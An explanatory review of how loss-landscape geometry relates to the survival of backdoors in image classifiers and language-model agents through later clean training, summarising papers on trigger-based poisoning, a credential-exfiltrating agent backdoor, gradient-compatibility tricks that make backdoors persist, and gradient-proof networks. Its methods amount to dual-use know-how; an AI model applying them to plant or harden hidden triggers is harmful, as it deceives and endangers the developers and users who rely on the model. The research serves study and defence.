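# Loss landscape geometry, flat minima and the persistence of backdoors after training

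## Backdoors and the loss landscape: the terms and a small example

A backdoor in a machine learning model is a trained behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On other inputs the model behaves like an ordinary one, so its owner may not notice the backdoor for a long time. Many owners also train the model further on their own data, which sometimes removes the backdoor and sometimes leaves it in place. Several research groups have looked for a geometric explanation of this difference. They treat the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) as a position and the model's error as the height of the ground there, and they study the shape of this surface, usually called the loss landscape, around a backdoored model.

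Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, built an early example of a backdoor using traffic signs. They trained a detector to sort US road signs into stop, speed-limit and warning signs, and included stop signs with a small yellow square, mislabelled as speed-limit signs, in its training images. The detector classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on ordinary images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a detector without the backdoor, so a buyer who tested it on ordinary signs would have had little reason to reject it. The trigger also worked outside the dataset. When they stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

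In a language model, the trigger can be a string of text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 6.9 billion weights to switch from English to German whenever the prompt contained a trigger, and to continue in English otherwise.

Two percentages describe how well such a backdoor works. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. For the yellow square, it was 90.3%. Clean accuracy is the share of correct answers on inputs without the trigger. An attacker wants both to be high, since people won't use a model that fails on ordinary inputs. Some papers also check how precisely the backdoor responds to its trigger. Souly and colleagues, for example, tested strings that resembled the trigger and counted how often the model correctly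 stayed in English.

Persistence is the survival of a backdoor through later training that does not target the trigger, and researchers measure it by the ASR after that training. If a defence lowers a backdoored model's ASR, the model is called repaired or, in many papers, "purified". Both terms describe a test result, and the weights may still retain some of the backdoor.

### Loss as a function of the weights

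Training uses a single number, the loss, to measure how wrong a model is. Classifiers and language models commonly use cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the desired output. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.6. The loss on a dataset is the average loss over its examples.

With the data held fixed, the loss depends on the weights alone. Write w for the full list of weights and L(w) for the loss at that setting. The gradient, ∇L(w), is the direction in which the loss rises fastest from w, and a training step moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction:

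w_new = w − η ∇L(w)

The number η is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. Training repeats this step many times, each time on a new small set of examples.

Fine-tuning is the same procedure started from an already trained model. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses example answers for the model to imitate. Clean data are examples with correct answers and no trigger. The parameter drift, δ = w_after − w_before, is the change in the weights during fine-tuning, and it has both a length and a direction.

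Suppose a developer fine-tunes a backdoored model on clean data. Every gradient then comes from examples that don't contain the trigger. But the backdoor and the ordinary behaviour depend on the same weights, so a step that improves the model on clean data may strengthen or weaken the backdoor as a side effect, or leave it nearly unchanged.

### Three losses that are easy to confuse

A backdoored model has at least three losses of interest, and papers do not always say which one they mean.

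The clean loss is the loss on clean data. It is low when the model does its ordinary job well.

The backdoor loss is the model's loss on triggered inputs, computed against the attacker's target output. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, define it as the average of −log p(a* | x_δ), where x_δ is an input containing the trigger and a* is the attacker's target. A low backdoor loss means the trigger is strongly linked to the target, so the backdoor works.

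The correct-answer loss on triggered inputs uses the same inputs and scores them against the right answer. It is high when the backdoor works.

For example, suppose a sign classifier receives a stop sign with the yellow square on it. The attacker wants the classifier to output "speed limit", but the right answer is "stop".

| State of the classifier | Probability of "speed limit" | Probability of "stop" | Backdoor loss | Correct-answer loss |
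|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor works | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 3.22 |
| Backdoor gone, sign read correctly | 0.03 | 0.96 | 3.51 | 0.04 |
| Backdoor gone, sign read as "warning" | 0.02 | 0.02 | 3.91 | 3.91 |

"The loss on triggered inputs is high" can therefore mean two opposite things. If it refers to the backdoor loss, the attack has failed, but if it refers to the correct-answer loss, the attack may well be working. Both losses are high when the classifier gives a third answer. They cannot both be low, because the two probabilities add up to at most 1, so at least one of them is 0.5 or less and the corresponding loss is at least 0.69.

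Both ways of scoring can occur in one paper. In an experiment on handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues scored triggered images against the attacker's labels, so a low error rate meant success for the attacker. When they retrained their US sign detector on Swedish signs, they scored triggered images against the true labels, so low accuracy meant success for the attacker. Accuracy was 61.6% on triggered images and 74.9% on clean ones.

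Readers can often tell which loss a paper has plotted by comparing it with the ASR. In *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors*, Pham, Ta and colleagues (2024) call the loss on poisoned samples, which carry the attacker's label, the "poisoning loss". In their plots of ordinary backdoors, this loss rises as the ASR falls, as a backdoor loss should.

The third row of the table matters for repair. In *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks*, Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2024) define the defender's goal as a model that gives a triggered input its true label. A classifier that labels every triggered stop sign as a warning sign has an ASR of zero but still misses that goal. An ASR near zero shows that the attacker's output has become rare, but confirming that the correct output has returned requires measuring the correct-answer loss or the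 accuracy on triggered inputs.

ASR also does not measure how strong a backdoor is. A classifier that gives "speed limit" a probability of 0.51 and one that gives it 0.99 both count as successes for the attacker, though their backdoor losses are 0.67 and 0.01. Two models can therefore both have an ASR of 100% and quite different backdoor losses. Some behaviours have no single target to count. Souly and colleagues also trained models to produce gibberish after a trigger, and for these they measured the rise in perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token. They treated a rise above 50 as the sign of a working attack.

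### Basins, sharpness and curvature

Each loss has its own landscape over the same set of weights. The same weights can be at a wide minimum of the clean loss and a narrow minimum of the backdoor loss, so a description of the landscape around a backdoored model is incomplete unless the loss is specified.

A basin is a connected region of weight space where a specified loss stays below a chosen threshold. Sharpness is how fast a specified loss rises as the weights move away from a point. The landscape is flat where the loss rises slowly.

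The standard mathematical tool for sharpness near a point is the Hessian, H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss in the weights. For a small drift δ,

L(w + δ) ≈ L(w) + ∇L(w)·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

The middle term is the gradient times the drift. At the bottom of a basin the gradient is zero, so the rise in loss comes from the curvature in the last term. The eigenvalues of H are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions, and the largest is the curvature in the sharpest direction. The trace is their sum, and dividing it by the number of weights gives the average curvature. Karim and colleagues measure smoothness with the largest eigenvalue and the trace, and treat low values as a sign of a smooth landscape.

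When the weights drift a distance r from the bottom of a basin, the largest eigenvalue determines the worst possible rise in loss, ½ r² λ_max, and the trace determines the average rise over all directions, r² Tr(H)/(2d), where d is the number of weights. In a model with billions of weights, the worst case can be much larger than the average, because a few sharp directions can raise the worst case a lot while barely changing the average.

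Curvature at a point describes only its immediate surroundings. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, measure sharpness over a neighbourhood of radius ρ instead, as the largest rise in loss that any move within that radius can cause:

sharpness = max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + ε) − L(w)

Their training method, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), looks for weights whose worst neighbour also has a low loss:

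minimise over w the value of max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + ε)

with a small penalty on the size of the weights added. Finding the true worst neighbour at every step would cost too much, so SAM approximates it. It computes the gradient at the current weights and moves a distance ρ uphill along it. It computes a second gradient at that higher point. Then it returns to the original weights and takes an ordinary downhill step with the second gradient. Each update costs two gradient computations where plain training needs one.

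Foret and colleagues designed SAM to help models do better on new data, not for security. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, SAM cut an image classifier's test error from 2.2% to 1.6%. Defenders have since run SAM on clean data to remove backdoors, while attackers have run it on a loss that includes triggered examples to make backdoors last. SAM can serve both purposes because it flattens whichever loss it is applied to, and the flatness of the clean loss and the flatness of the backdoor loss are different properties of a model.

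### Straight lines between models, and barriers

Curvature describes the ground around one model. To compare two models of the same architecture, researchers often walk from one to the other. Linear interpolation mixes the two lists of weights,

w(t) = (1 − t) w₁ + t w₂

with t running from 0 to 1. At t = 0 the mixture is the first model, at t = 1 it is the second, and at t = 0.5 every weight is the average of the two. Each value of t gives a complete model, so one can run it on data and plot its clean loss, its backdoor loss or its ASR.

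A barrier is the greatest height of the loss on the path above the straight line that joins the losses at the two ends. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025), which takes the definition from Entezari and colleagues, gives the formula for linear interpolation. In the notation used here it reads

barrier = max over t of L(w(t)) − ((1 − t) L(w₁) + t L(w₂))

If two models each have a loss of 0.1, and the loss along the straight path between them peaks at 2.1 at the midpoint, the barrier is 2.1 − 0.1 = 2.0. The 0.1 subtracted here is the linear interpolation between the two end losses, which is constant because they are equal. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) notes that two independently trained networks typically have a large barrier between them. Researchers usually call two models linearly connected when the barrier is near zero.

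A variant in *BUMP* (2026) subtracts the plain average of the two end losses, and its definition covers only models whose losses are nearly equal. This restriction matters for backdoors because a backdoored model and its repaired version have very unequal backdoor losses by design. If the backdoor loss climbs steadily from 0.1 at the backdoored model to 2.1 at the repaired one, the barrier measured against the straight line is zero. Measured against the average of the ends, 1.1, the same path appears to have a barrier of 1.0, although it has no hump. The straight-line formula is therefore the one to use between a backdoored model and its repaired version.

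Even then, the loss can be high on a path with a low barrier. A zero barrier means that the loss never rises above the straight line between its values at the two ends, and a path that climbs to a high loss can satisfy that. For the clean loss between two good models, both ends are low, so a zero barrier does mean that every mixture is good. The backdoor loss may be high at one end, so one also has to check its value at each end.

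### A landscape with two weights

A model with only two weights, u and v, is enough to show how these quantities fit together and where they mislead. Let its backdoor loss be

L(u, v) = ½ (100u² + 0.01v²)

and let the backdoored model sit at u = 0, v = 0, where this loss is zero and the backdoor works perfectly. The Hessian has the entries 100 and 0.01 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its largest eigenvalue is 100 and its trace is 100.01. By either measure this is a sharp minimum.

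Suppose that fine-tuning the model on clean data produces a drift of length 0.3. If all of it lies along u, the backdoor loss rises by ½ × 100 × 0.09 = 4.5. If all of it lies along v, the loss rises by ½ × 0.01 × 0.09 = 0.00045, ten thousand times less. If the loss is the cross-entropy on a single triggered input, the drift along u lowers the probability of the attacker's output from 1 to about 0.011, which nearly removes the backdoor, while the drift along v lowers it only to about 0.99955, which leaves the backdoor almost intact.

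Both cases start from the same model, so any measure of sharpness taken there is the same for both. The largest curvature is 100. The sharpness as Foret and colleagues define it, with a radius of 0.3, is 4.5, because the highest loss at that distance lies along u. The outcomes differ because the model drifts in a different direction in each case, and that direction depends on the clean data, so no measurement on the backdoor loss alone could have distinguished them.

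Sharpness still affects whether the backdoor survives. If the curvature along u were 1 instead of 100, the drift of 0.3 in that direction would raise the loss by only 0.045, leaving the attacker's output with a probability of 0.96. A flatter backdoor basin survives more kinds of drift. The length of the drift also matters, since a drift of 30 along v raises the loss by 4.5, as much as the drift of 0.3 along u does at the original curvature of 100. Survival in this example depends on the curvature, the length of the drift and its angle to the sharp direction.

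If "low" means a backdoor loss below 0.5, the basin extends from −0.1 to 0.1 along u and from −10 to 10 along v. It is a hundred times as long as it is wide, so it can fairly be called narrow or wide, depending on the direction. The interpolation barrier can also be zero even when the backdoor is lost. On the straight line from the starting point (t = 0) to the model at u = 0.3 (t = 1), the backdoor loss is 4.5t², which rises to 4.5 without ever exceeding 4.5t, the line joining the losses at the two ends.

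A drift in a random direction raises the loss by 2.25 on average here, halfway between the two extremes. If we add 998 weights with a curvature of 0.01 each, the average rise for a drift of length 0.3 falls to about 0.005, but the largest eigenvalue is still 100 and the worst case is still 4.5. Random noise would then be a poor substitute for fine-tuning that happens to move along the one sharp direction.

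Large language models show a contrast of this kind, at least for their ordinary abilities. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) changed the weights of several models along chosen directions and measured their scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety. Along random directions, the scores stayed level for some distance and then collapsed. Along the worst direction the researchers found, even a short move destroyed every ability they tested. Fine-tuning directions fell between these extremes and differed by task. Moving the weights along the direction produced by ten steps of fine-tuning on harmful examples quickly ruined the safety score but left the other scores intact.

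Chen and colleagues tested no backdoors, so their result lends the two-weight example only indirect support. The basins' level floors and steep walls appeared mainly when they scored each answer as right or wrong. The landscape was smooth under likelihood-based tests, which register gradual changes in probability. They argue that the basins are not only a product of the scoring threshold, because the wording of the models' answers often changed inside a basin while the final answer stayed correct. ASR also counts each output as a success or a failure, so a plot of ASR may show a plateau and a cliff where a plot of the backdoor loss shows a steady climb.

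The example assumes a drift and so leaves out the step that matters most in practice. In a real model, the clean data determine the drift through thousands of gradient steps, and experiments on where those steps lead have had mixed results. *Broadening the Backdoor Basin* reports that many language-model backdoors do not survive ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Others have survived safety training. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) reports a case in which the model still produced gibberish after the trigger on up to 100% of prompts. Souly and colleagues found that their German-switching backdoors all began with an ASR near 100% and lost it gradually under continued clean training, at rates that varied with how the backdoor had been inserted. Of two such backdoors, the one that faded faster at first was the stronger one after 3,000 steps, which led the researchers to doubt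 that a single number can express persistence. The later training did not target the trigger in any of these cases, and the results leave open when training that never shows the trigger removes a backdoor.

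## How training on clean data acts on a backdoor

Fine-tuning on clean data changes a backdoor only as a side effect, and Zhan and colleagues estimate that side effect for a single training step. Write θ for the current weights, G_cl for the gradient of the clean loss at θ, and G_bd for the gradient of the backdoor loss at the same point. The step moves the weights by −η G_cl, where η is the learning rate, and the backdoor loss becomes

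L_bd(θ − η G_cl) ≈ L_bd(θ) − η G_bd·G_cl

The last term contains the inner product of the two gradients, which is the sum of their weight-by-weight products. A step that lowers the clean loss also lowers the backdoor loss if the inner product is positive, and raises it if the inner product is negative. The formula is a first-order estimate, obtained from the earlier expansion of the loss by setting δ = −η G_cl and dropping the curvature term.

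With a learning rate of 0.01, an inner product of −2 adds 0.02 to the backdoor loss. If a sign classifier starts with a backdoor loss of 0.05, the loss rises to 0.07, and the probability of "speed limit" on the triggered stop sign falls from 0.95 to about 0.93. An inner product of +2 would lower the loss by 0.02, so training on the clean data would strengthen the backdoor even though none of the examples contain that behaviour.

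If the inner product is zero, the backdoor loss does not change to first order. This happens when the two gradients are perpendicular, for instance because the clean task and the backdoor depend on different weights, or when either gradient is zero. The clean gradient shrinks as the model fits its training data, and the backdoor gradient shrinks as the attacker trains the backdoor to a low loss.

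### From one step to thousands

Fine-tuning takes thousands of steps, and multiplying the one-step estimate by the number of steps gives unrealistic results. Over 3,000 steps, an inner product of −2 would add 60 to the backdoor loss, and one of +2 would subtract 60, even though cross-entropy loss cannot fall below zero. The multiplication fails because the estimate uses the slopes at the starting weights, and both slopes change as the weights move.

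The two-weight model from the previous section shows how large the error can be. Its backdoored model sits at the bottom of the basin, where the backdoor gradient is zero. Suppose the clean data push the weight u up by 0.01 at each step (a learning rate of 0.01 and a clean gradient of length 1). The estimate made at the start is zero, whether it covers one step or thirty. But the backdoor gradient grows with every step, and after thirty steps u is 0.3 and the backdoor loss is 4.5, so the backdoor has almost gone. Recomputing the estimate at each step and adding up the results gives 4.35. The remaining 0.15 comes from the curvature within the individual steps.

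In real training, each step uses a different small batch of examples, so the clean gradient varies. The formula also assumes plain gradient steps, while common optimisers such as AdamW rescale the step for each weight separately. Zhan and colleagues therefore treat their formula as a local approximation that does not predict the whole course of training.

Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, include a term for the length of the drift. For a drift of length Δ, their bound reads

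L_bd(after) ≤ L_bd(before) + (β/2) Δ² − υ Δ G cos φ

Here φ is the angle between the clean and backdoor gradients, β limits how fast the loss can curve upwards, and υ and G are positive constants that set the scale of the gradients. Doubling the drift doubles the alignment term and quadruples the curvature term. Cui and colleagues conclude that if the two gradients point in exactly the same direction, fine-tuning cannot raise the backdoor loss. Their bound supports this only for a drift shorter than 2υG/β, because the curvature term is larger beyond that length. Their proof also treats all of fine-tuning as one step along the initial clean gradient, a simplification that failed in the two-weight model.

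### Networks that gradient descent cannot change

If the clean gradient is exactly zero, the first step leaves the weights in place, and so does every later step. This is the only case in which adding up the estimates is safe, because they are all zero and correct.

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) call a network with weights w persistent to gradient descent, for a loss ℓ, if ∇ℓ(w) = 0. This is a condition on the gradient at one point, whereas a backdoor is persistent in the other sense if its ASR survives later training. The first implies the second if the training uses only gradient descent on that loss, because the weights never change. They prove that every neural network N, including one with a backdoor, has an equivalent N′ that gives the same output on every input and is persistent for every loss. N′ has one more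 layer than N and is at most a constant factor larger.

The intuition comes from threshold units, which output 1 if a weighted sum of their inputs reaches a certain value and 0 otherwise. A small change in one weight usually leaves the sum on the same side of the threshold, so the output does not change. The output is then locally constant as a function of the weights, and its slope is zero. A loss that depends on the weights only through the network's outputs is also flat there, whatever the data. Goldwasser and colleagues also state that changing any single weight in N′ by less than 3/2 leaves the output the same on every input. This margin does not cover changes to many weights together. The distance 3/2 is also not meaningful in general, because multiplying all of a threshold unit's weights and its threshold by ten does not change what the unit computes, but makes the same shift ten times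 smaller relative to the weights.

Small changes to the weights of N′ have no effect on its outputs, so every loss is flat around it, with zero gradient and zero curvature. N′ need not be at a minimum, however, and may do badly on the developer's data.

Anyone who fine-tuned a network like this would notice something wrong, because the training loss would stay at exactly its initial value on any dataset, even on a new task at which the network fails. A single gradient computation would return zero for every weight. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that their related backdoor, which uses digital signatures as triggers, is undetectable to an observer who can only send inputs and read outputs. They leave open how far a backdoor that withstands inspection of the weights can also withstand gradient descent. The developer could also use a penalty on the size of the weights, which many training recipes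 include. The theorem does not cover this penalty because it depends on the weights directly.

Goldwasser and colleagues argue that their signature backdoor often has zero gradients in only one part of the network, because the component that checks for the trigger outputs the same negative result on all ordinary inputs. These would be harder to notice than zero gradients throughout the network, since the rest of the network would train as usual and the loss curve would look normal.

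Ordinary image classifiers show a weaker form of this. *Fine-Pruning* (2018), a paper on a defence that removes neurons and then fine-tunes, explains that fine-tuning alone fails because clean data do not activate the backdoor neurons. The gradients for these neurons are therefore close to zero, and fine-tuning leaves them largely unchanged. Removing neurons first forces the backdoor into neurons that fine-tuning can reach.

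Close to zero is not exactly zero, however, so dormant neurons may slow the loss of a backdoor without preventing it. How quickly a backdoor fades also depends on how the attacker inserted it. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) describes a classifier for German road signs that a user fine-tunes on a smaller set of Belgian ones. A backdoor from mislabelled training images, like the one in the yellow-square example, faded slowly, while one that the attacker had set by hand in the weights disappeared after a single pass through the data.

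### Ordinary backdoors in software agents

Zhan and colleagues tracked ordinary backdoors through the kind of training that a developer might give a language model bought from a supplier. Their models, with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters (3B, 7B and 30B), were agents that fix software bugs by reading files and running commands. The trigger was a short comment in the code, and the attacker wanted the model to issue a command that uploads a credentials file to an outside server.

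After inserting the backdoor, the researchers trained the model as a developer unaware of it would. They ran 3,000 SFT updates on 5,000 clean records of agents solving tasks, or almost five passes through the data. They then ran 150 steps of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training favours the higher-scoring attempts.

| Model | ASR before clean training | ASR after SFT | ASR after reinforcement learning |
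|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7B | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30B | 100% | 7% | 8% |

SFT removed most but not all of the backdoor at every size. The ASR fluctuated as it fell.

Each figure comes from 100 triggered prefixes, which are records of an agent's work up to some point that include the trigger. The model continues each prefix once. The one-point changes during reinforcement learning in the 3B and 30B models are therefore each a net change of one prefix. Seven successes in 100 are compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 14%, and twenty with about 13% to 29%. This uncertainty is far smaller than the fall during SFT but far larger than the difference between the 3B and 30B models.

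A second test placed the trigger at the first possible point in the task instead of at a random point, as in the other test. The 30B model's ASR rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, a net gain of six prefixes. If six prefixes changed from failure to success and none changed back, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 3% of the time. If eight changed to success and two changed back, the probability would be 11%. The rise may be real, but this test isn't enough to establish that.

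Stronger evidence of a rise comes from an earlier version of the experiment, in which the datasets for inserting the backdoor, for SFT and for testing partly overlapped. There, the 7B model's ASR on early triggers rose from 51% to 70% during reinforcement learning. A difference of nineteen prefixes is hard to attribute to the choice of prefixes, although another training run might give a different result. Zhan and colleagues consider it unresolved why such increases happen and whether they can be reproduced.

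The earlier version also shows how much the outcome depends on the details of the experiment. After SFT, the ASR with randomly placed triggers was 40% for the 7B model and 49% for the 3B model, compared with 20% and 8% with fully separate data. The 3B model had the higher ASR in the earlier version but the lower one with separate data, so the table above is weak evidence about the effect of model size. The training procedures were the same. Familiar tasks in the test set may have helped the backdoor, or results may vary a great deal between training runs.

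The backdoor may have survived the reinforcement-learning stage because the weights changed little, rather than because reinforcement learning is gentler on backdoors than SFT. The SFT stage used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ for 3,000 updates, while the reinforcement-learning stage that followed began at 5 × 10⁻⁷ and ran for 150. The learning rate multiplied by the number of updates is about 2,000 times larger for SFT, though this product is only a rough guide to how far the weights moved. Separating the effect of the type of training from that of its amount would require comparing the two methods at equal parameter drift.

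More SFT lowered the ASR much further when the records were new to the model. Another 3,100 updates on the same 5,000 records lowered the 7B model's ASR only from 20% to 17%. Zhan and colleagues also continued training from a point near the end of that run, using either the old records or new ones. The ASR remained at 16% over 800 further updates on the old records, but fell to 2% after 3,100 updates on 4,871 records that the model had not seen.

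The first-order formula suggests a possible reason. A model trained many times on the same records fits them well, so the clean gradient is small and barely affects the model, including the backdoor. New records produce a larger gradient. The comparison does not prove this, because the new records came from failed attempts at tasks, the old ones came from successful attempts, and the two continuations differed in length.

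The 30B persistence figures also may not carry over to a backdoor that leaves normal performance intact, because this one damaged the model. Before the backdoor, the model solved 101 of 300 tasks on SWE-bench Lite, a standard test of bug fixing. Afterward it solved 20, and clean training did not restore the lost performance. A buyer who compared the model with the original would have noticed the drop.

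### Backdoor strength and gradient compatibility

Zhan and colleagues read two factors off their formula. The first is the strength of the backdoor before clean training,

S = −log(L_bd + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that keeps the logarithm finite. A lower backdoor loss gives a higher S. The second is gradient compatibility,

C = G_bd·G_cl / ‖G_bd‖

which is the part of the clean gradient that lies along the backdoor gradient. If C is positive, a clean step should lower the backdoor loss, and if C is negative, it should raise it.

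To test the factors, they made variants of one backdoored model with different values of S and C and put each through the same SFT at least twice. Among variants with C close to zero, ASR after SFT ranged from 23% for the weakest backdoors to as much as 95% for the strongest. Among variants of similar strength, ASR generally rose with C, with some reversals. These sweeps used the earlier, overlapping datasets. The results show that both measurements, taken before SFT, help predict how much of the backdoor survives it.

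The results give weaker support to the formula as the explanation. The formula adds the initial loss to the other terms, and the initial losses barely differ. In the two groups that varied C, strength was about 12.9 and 14.6, which corresponds to backdoor losses of roughly 0.0000025 and 0.0000005. A difference of 0.000002 cannot matter when the loss has to reach about 0.7 before the attacker's output stops being the most likely.

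The logarithm may better explain why strength matters. When the model chooses between two outputs, S nearly equals the margin by which its score for the attacker's output exceeds its score for the alternative. Clean training has to reduce this margin to zero before the output changes.

The measured compatibility of the original backdoors suggests a similar gap between formula and outcome. On clean data similar to the developer's, it was −0.121 for the 3B model, −0.079 for the 7B model and −0.135 for the 30B model. All three values are negative, and all three backdoors faded. The 7B model had the least negative compatibility and the greatest strength, and it kept the highest ASR, but three models of different sizes are weak evidence of a trend.

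The predicted change is too small to explain the result. At the learning rate used, with a backdoor gradient of length 1, the 7B value implies that backdoor loss rises by about 0.000004 per step, or 0.012 over 3,000 steps. That would leave the backdoor essentially intact, but four-fifths of the attacks stopped working. Either the gradients must have changed greatly during training, or the optimiser's steps must have differed greatly from plain gradient steps. The sign of C at the start can still be informative, but most of the erosion happens later in training, when the curvature of the backdoor loss also contributes.

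The sweeps also leave the causal question partly open. Zhan and colleagues note that they could vary strength and compatibility only approximately independently. The sweeps did not hold curvature fixed, so the variants may have differed in that too. Compatibility was measured on the same clean data used in the subsequent SFT, which are the most favorable conditions for predicting the effect of that training.

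Two failed variants from a related experiment issued the attacker's command on 99% and 87% of clean inputs, and SFT reduced their ASR to zero within the first pass through the data. Clean data can remove such a backdoor more directly because the malicious output appears on clean inputs and raises the clean loss. A backdoor that activates only on its trigger produces no such error. Both variants also had negative compatibility, so the experiment does not show how much each property contributed.

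Attackers can deliberately make a backdoor more persistent. Zhan and colleagues adjusted both factors before release and raised the 7B model's attack success rate after supervised fine-tuning from 20% to 74%.

### Different histories, different outcomes

In smaller language models, standard backdoors can fade faster still. Cui and colleagues trained three models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters to refuse to answer when a movie review contained the trigger. They then fine-tuned the models on clean reviews, and later on mathematics and programming. In the smallest model, the ASR of a standard backdoor fell from 100% to 70% after the clean reviews and to 10% after the mathematics and programming. In a 1B model, it fell from 87% to 4% and then to 2%. The backdoor in the 1.5B model had an initial ASR of only 46% and was gone after the clean reviews.

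Backdoors that the attacker inserted by editing the weights directly, instead of training on poisoned examples, behaved differently. Over the two rounds, the ASR of the edited backdoor fell from 69% to 51% in the smallest model, rose from 49% to 55% in the 1B model, and hardly changed in the 1.5B model, from 53% to 52%. A high ASR at release is therefore a poor predictor of persistence across insertion methods. Direct changes to the weights do not always last, however, as the hand-set backdoor in the road-sign classifier vanished after one pass.

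Cui and colleagues attribute the fading of the standard backdoor to a conflict between gradients. They report a cosine similarity of 0.20 between the backdoor's gradient and the clean one, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The first-order formula predicts that a positive similarity like this would slightly strengthen the backdoor, but the ASR fell from 100% to 70%. They measured the gradients at the model's last internal layer rather than in its weights, so the result does not refute the formula, but it does not support the idea of a conflict either.

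Clean training can also make a backdoor more effective. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) placed poisoned documents in the pretraining data, the text from which a language model first learns. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that carry out commands on a computer. Right after pretraining, the ASR was low because the models had not yet learned the conversation format the agents use. SFT taught them the format, and the ASR of the 4B model rose to 92.0% for one of two triggers. It was 91.3% after training on human preferences between answers and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. For the other trigger, the ASR was 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5% after the same three stages.

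These percentages come from a looser measure of success than the one used for the bug-fixing agents. Hu and colleagues give the model 32 attempts at each prompt and count a success if any attempt contains the attacker's command, since a deployed agent may meet a trigger many times. If the chance of success were the same for every prompt, a rate of about 8% per attempt would produce the 92%. The 92% therefore does not show that this backdoor is stronger than the one in the 7B bug-fixing agent, where 20% remained when measured with a single attempt per prefix.

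ASR may have risen during SFT because the model learned a format in which it could express a link between trigger and command that had been in the weights since pretraining, rather than because clean gradients strengthened that link. A developer who tested only the pretrained model would have found a low ASR and might have concluded that clean training had little to remove.

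## Curvature in backdoored and clean image classifiers

The first-order formula leaves out curvature, which is central to one group's explanation of how backdoors form and can be removed. *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning* (Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues, 2023) reported that backdoored image classifiers end training in sharper minima than clean ones, and that moving them to a flatter minimum removes the backdoor. Karim and colleagues added a theorem and a second repair method in their 2024 paper.

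Their main experiments use CIFAR-10 and PreActResNet18, a convolutional network with 18 layers. They trained one clean classifier and a series of backdoored ones, then estimated the largest eigenvalue and the trace of each classifier's Hessian. The largest eigenvalue was 20.1 for the clean classifier and between 514 and 718 for eight backdoors, or 26 to 36 times as high. If we ignore the slope, a drift of length 0.05 in the sharpest direction would raise the loss by 0.025 in the clean classifier and by 0.72 in a backdoored one whose largest eigenvalue is 574.

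The table gives the preprint's results for four backdoors, before and after repair. BadNets uses a small patch as its trigger, Blend mixes a faint image into the whole picture, Trojan uses another fixed pattern, and Dynamic adapts its trigger to each input.

| Backdoor | Largest eigenvalue | Trace | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 573.8 → 2.79 | 6,625.8 → 16.94 | 100% → 1.86% | 92.96% → 88.32% |
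| Blend | 715.5 → 2.43 | 7,598.3 → 16.18 | 100% → 0.38% | 94.11% → 91.17% |
| Trojan | 616.3 → 2.74 | 8,046.4 → 17.32 | 100% → 2.64% | 89.57% → 84.21% |
| Dynamic | 564.2 → 1.19 | 7,108.5 → 8.36 | 100% → 1.17% | 92.52% → 90.97% |

The repaired classifiers are flatter and less accurate than the one that never had a backdoor. Sharpness is therefore a poor measure of how much of a backdoor remains. The clean classifier has an eigenvalue of 20.1 and no backdoor, while a BadNets classifier that Karim and colleagues repaired by ordinary fine-tuning had an eigenvalue of 4.42 but still had an attack success rate of 4.87%.

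Karim and colleagues also tracked the largest eigenvalue during training. It differed little between clean and backdoored classifiers at first, but the gap became clear as the backdoored ones approached their final attack success rate (ASR) and clean accuracy, which were nearly stable after 100 passes through the data. During repair, the eigenvalue and the ASR fell together. They report similar contrasts for five other architectures and for a 12-class subset of ImageNet.

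### Which images and labels the Hessian covers

In the 2023 preprint, Karim and colleagues write that they computed the loss on the clean training set. In the 2024 paper, they write that they used training samples with their true labels, and an appendix explains that these include triggered images. Yet the two papers report the same eigenvalues and traces for the backdoored classifiers, down to the last digit, so they probably describe the same measurement. According to the later paper, each Hessian was computed on one batch of 200 images.

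If the batch held only clean images, the figures measure the curvature of the clean loss. A weight that affects only triggered inputs adds nothing to that curvature, so the high values must come from weights that both the backdoor and the model's ordinary behaviour use.

If the batch also held triggered images with their right labels, the figures partly describe the correct-answer loss on triggered inputs. This loss is high while the backdoor works, so the classifier is not at a minimum of it, and "sharper minimum" is the wrong description. The choice of label can also create curvature. Let z_k be the classifier's score for class k, p_k the resulting probability, and y_k equal to 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. The Hessian of the cross-entropy loss on one image is

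H = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J + Σ_k (p_k − y_k) ∇²z_k

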